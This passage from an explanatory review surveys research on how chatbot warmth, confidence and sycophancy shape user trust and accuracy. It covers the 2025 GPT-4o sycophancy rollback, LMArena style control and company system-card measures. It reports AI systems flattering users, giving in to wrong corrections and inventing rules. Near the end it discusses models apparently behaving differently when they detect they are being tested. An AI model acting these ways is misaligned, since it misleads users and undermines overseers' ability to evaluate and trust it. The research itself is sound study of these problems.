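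How much people rely on a given phrase can also differ between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test with 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, and each person did half the task in English. They multiplied people's reliance on confident wording by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong.

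| Language | Reliance on confident wording | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, presumably because hedging is normal politeness in that language. A style that English-speaking raters find suitably cautious may not sound cautious to speakers of other languages.

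The products are estimates, not observed errors. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from MMLU, and multiplying them assumes that people accept confident wrong answers as readily as confident right ones. Rathi and colleagues also cite a study by Xu, Song and Lee in which expressing moderate uncertainty increased trust, so hedging does not always reduce it.

### Friendly and conversational answers

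*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how much people rely on its answers, even though warmth gives no explicit information about whether an answer is right. In the experiment, 199 people received six difficult multiple-choice questions and could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that got three of them right. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, while the rest used a warm version that gave the same opening answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic together. Everyone could use other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

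When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version about doubled the odds that someone agreed with it ($e^{0.72}\approx 2.1$, $p=0.03$). The paper presents this as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance. But warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by nearly as much ($e^{0.66}\approx 1.9$, $p=0.057$, narrowly missing significance). The simplest reading is that people accepted more of what the warm chatbot told them, right or wrong. Whether this is harmful would depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

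Warmth had no significant effect on people's accuracy. This can happen even if people agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers, because each question had four options and someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may pick another wrong one. The researchers also tested many other effects, so the effect on agreement needs to be replicated.

Warmth also did not significantly change how much people fact-checked, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less, so fact-checking tools may be least helpful to the users who most need them.

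Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied conversational style and checking tools together in a preregistered experiment on false health advice. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list, received a false answer and rated how credible it was. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four arrangements for checking:

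- no checking tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a checking button that people had to click before going on
- a checking button that they could ignore

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One answer made the absurd claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a university news report on the study.

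Liao and Sundar explain this through what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In their account, a conversational style makes that assumption less likely to come to mind. The experiment varied the style but not the assumption, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that style raised credibility.

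The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a checking button, which nearly half did when it was optional. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with. The compulsory button is a fairer test of the tool because it removes that choice.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment could measure over-reliance but not trust calibration as a whole. A conversational style might also make sound medical advice more credible, which would benefit patients who would otherwise ignore it.

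Friendliness does not always make chatbots more appealing. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not increase people's acceptance of them. Some raters in *HumT DumT* were also put off by chatbots that claimed to care. These were judgements of liking, though, and a user who finds a chatbot gushing may still believe what it tells them about a medicine.

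### When the chatbot takes the user's side

A friendly reply can also tell users that they behaved well, which is a matter of content as well as tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, do this in response to 11,587 requests and statements about personal matters. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This probably means percentage points, because 49% is close to the average of the results on three sets of material (48%, 51% and 47%). The 51% comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

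The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how people who received the sycophantic replies differed from the others, in points on a seven-point scale.

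| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Training a model on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

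The tone experiment is the most relevant to style training because it varied warmth separately from agreement. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, and it did not strengthen the effect of sycophancy. If anything, warmth reduced the extra moral trust that people placed in a sycophantic reply, though that result was barely significant. In this setting, then, endorsement rather than friendliness changed people's minds. The dilemmas had no factual answer, so the result does not rule out the effect of warmth that Yazan and colleagues report for factual questions.

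People trusted a reply more and rated it higher if they believed a human had written it, but labelling it as human or AI made no significant difference to how far it changed their judgement.

None of these comparisons included a neutral reply. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the comparison model in the imagined dilemmas to be critical but polite, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. On the other hand, each participant had only one short encounter, and Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

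### From scripted answers to trained models

None of these experiments compared the same model before and after style-oriented fine-tuning. Most used edited text or instructions to a model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the live-chat study, describes the model people talked to as a custom model that the researchers had modified. However, the modification changed which actions the model endorsed as well as how it sounded.

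Band and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both tested people's reactions to trained models, but neither team trained for warmth. Readers' predictions became better calibrated in Band's experiment, while evaluators approved more wrong answers in Wen's.

Scripted answers hold accuracy fixed, which is necessary to isolate the effect of style. But real fine-tuning may change both accuracy and acceptance, and the two effects multiply. For example, a hypothetical chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and its users accept 60% of those, or 12. If a warmer tone raises that acceptance rate to 70%, they accept 14. If the training also adds seven errors, about the average that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, they accept about 19. A scripted experiment would capture only two of the roughly seven additional wrong answers that users accept.

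## Case reports and measurements from deployed chatbots

Companies seldom publish much about how a newly trained chatbot behaves with its users. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account in 2025, after it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The company wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive. By Sunday, staff could see that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

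OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

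An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply that corrects the user's mistake scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a reply that goes along with the mistake scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. Raising approval's share to 50% puts agreement ahead, 0.70 to 0.60, although neither signal has changed. The two replies tie at 37.5%. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights.

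The OpenAI case resembles the experiments of Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to tell simulated users what they wanted to hear. It is weaker evidence that ratings caused the behavior, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. But the raters were real people, and the model was a finished product that had passed the company's checks.

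Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, tested its safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. It did well on the test questions, and the users liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

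The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people used the chatbot. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so if users reward flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in both training and testing. Cheng and colleagues later found in experiments that people rate sycophantic replies more highly.

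OpenAI promised to add tests of sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Neither account gives error rates for the two versions of GPT-4o, so it remains unknown whether the flattering version also got more facts wrong.

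### Llama 4 and style control

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by public votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted on Willison's blog, cited a score of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version".

Meta's customised version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference. The standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

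Ranks exaggerate such gaps because many models have nearly equal scores. The Decoder notes that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. Still, voters evidently liked one version of Maverick much more than the other.

LMArena can estimate how much of a model's appeal comes from its formatting. The method, style control, dates from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$ and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

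$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, as in the formula for reward models. The four $z$ values compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that the regression finds for that feature. If $f$ is the length or the count, then

$$z=\text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

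Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token difference gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020).

The weight for length was 0.249, and the other three weights were between 0.019 and 0.031. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one beats it about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more headers wins only 50.6% of the time.

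Small advantages of this kind moved some models a long way in August 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting alone changed the rankings of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini more than controlling for length alone, although LMSYS calls length the dominant factor. Length and formatting are hard to separate because long answers tend to have more lists and headers. When the regression left out length, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

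With style control, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had been its only advantages over the standard version, it should have fallen much further. It may have given better answers, or it may have had a more appealing tone, which the four style-control features do not measure.

Later that month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emojis to the regression. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and Grok 3 then dropped in rank, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but after controlling for length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. The weight for emojis was close to zero.

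Very negative answers did unexpectedly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The examples on the page suggest that voters may have been responding to correctness rather than tone. The very negative answer correctly tells a user that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense. The mildly negative one scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail, then answers a riddle incorrectly by concluding that a girl with one sister has seven sisters.

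Both analyses are observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If it does, style control removes credit the model deserves. Style control also doesn't correct for an assertive manner, because none of its features measure it. The corrected score is still a measure of preference. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most factual errors even when told to look for them, and LMArena's voters are not given that instruction.

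### What the companies measure in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, provide more information about factual errors and sycophancy than user votes do. The measures differ between companies and sometimes between cards from the same company.

OpenAI has tested its models on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader that could search the web. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the system card for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025:

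| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

About one in 17 GPT-5.2 responses still had a major error. The site describes the improvement as 30% to 40%, which fits the 34% fall in flawed responses between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The fall since GPT-5 is only 21%, because GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

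Abstention needs a separate measure, because a model can know more than its rivals and still guess more often when it doesn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Anthropic's 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, the model ranked first for factual recall on an outside test called AA-Omniscience but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. It also ranked first on the test's overall index, which balances recall against these wrong answers.

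These results are compatible because a model can score higher overall and still make more false statements. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Another answers 40 correctly and 15 wrongly, and abstains on 45. If the score is correct answers minus wrong answers, the first model leads 30 to 25, yet it makes twice as many false statements. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer three quarters of the time instead of abstaining, compared with one quarter for the second model.

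Anthropic measures sycophancy with an automated audit, in which AI investigators probe a model in many conversations and score it from 1 (best) to 10. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reports the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations, and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The gap to a perfect score of 1 therefore fell from 0.77 to 0.60.

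The audit counts unwarranted praise, agreement or contrition. A model can therefore lose points even when its facts are right, and the average score doesn't measure how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one because of a user's false belief. Reducing sycophancy can also make a model's tone worse. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports marked improvements in hallucination and sycophancy over Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

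Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, so part of the small improvement in these models' sycophancy scores could come from better recognition of tests. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also lists test awareness as a limitation of its alignment evaluations.

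Wu and colleagues found that Google's model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash include assessments of the tone of refusals. Refusal tone is a narrower subject than tone in ordinary conversation and has little to do with accuracy.

None of these figures compares one model's accuracy under different personality settings. They therefore do not show whether turning up the warmth in ChatGPT makes its answers less reliable, as warmth training did to models in the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues. Comparing successive models does not isolate the effect of style either, because other abilities change at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors, but the models also improved at coding, reasoning and vision.

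### Written rules about honesty and uncertainty

Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in a constitution, and assesses how well each model follows it in system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as part of honesty. The model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. Other tests in the card cover invented facts, questions with false premises and pressure to give in to a user.

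Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. This comparison ranks it against earlier Claude models, but it can't replace a calibration metric such as expected calibration error (ECE).

Writing a rule down also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but the audit of Mythos 5.2 suggests that the model often does not.

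### Verbal habits and accuracy

Users complain about chatbots' manner far more often than companies publish figures on it. Wu and colleagues reviewed such complaints about eight developers' chatbots, along with research and official documents, up to 1 October 2026. They looked at habits such as routine praise, canned empathy and stock phrases, which they distinguish from sycophancy. A chatbot can endorse a user's false belief without using any stock phrases, or use them while correctly rejecting the belief.

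Many of the complaints are about style rather than accuracy. Users of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash criticised its strange coined terms and convoluted sentences, but users in the same discussion also praised its work on several technical tasks. One user of GPT-6 Astra found its prose dense and tiring to read. Other complaints are about accuracy. In May 2026 a reporter challenged a correct answer from ByteDance's Doubao app with a wrong one, and the app changed its answer and apologised casually. Another user asked a preview of DeepSeek V4 to extract rules from documents and got an elaborate plan with rules that the documents did not contain.

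These are single reports, often without the full prompt or the exact model, so they cannot show how common either kind of problem is, but they do suggest what to count. Wu and colleagues propose recording a model's first answer, the user's challenge, any new evidence and the revised answer, then separating changes towards the truth from changes away from it. A model that abandons a wrong answer after a good objection should not count as sycophantic. Wu and colleagues also warn that banning particular phrases can change a model's wording without changing its judgements. For example, removing every "Great question!" might satisfy critics of the style without fixing the Doubao error.

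Anyone repeating such tests has to record the date as well as the model's name, because a developer can replace a model without renaming it. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repeating itself.
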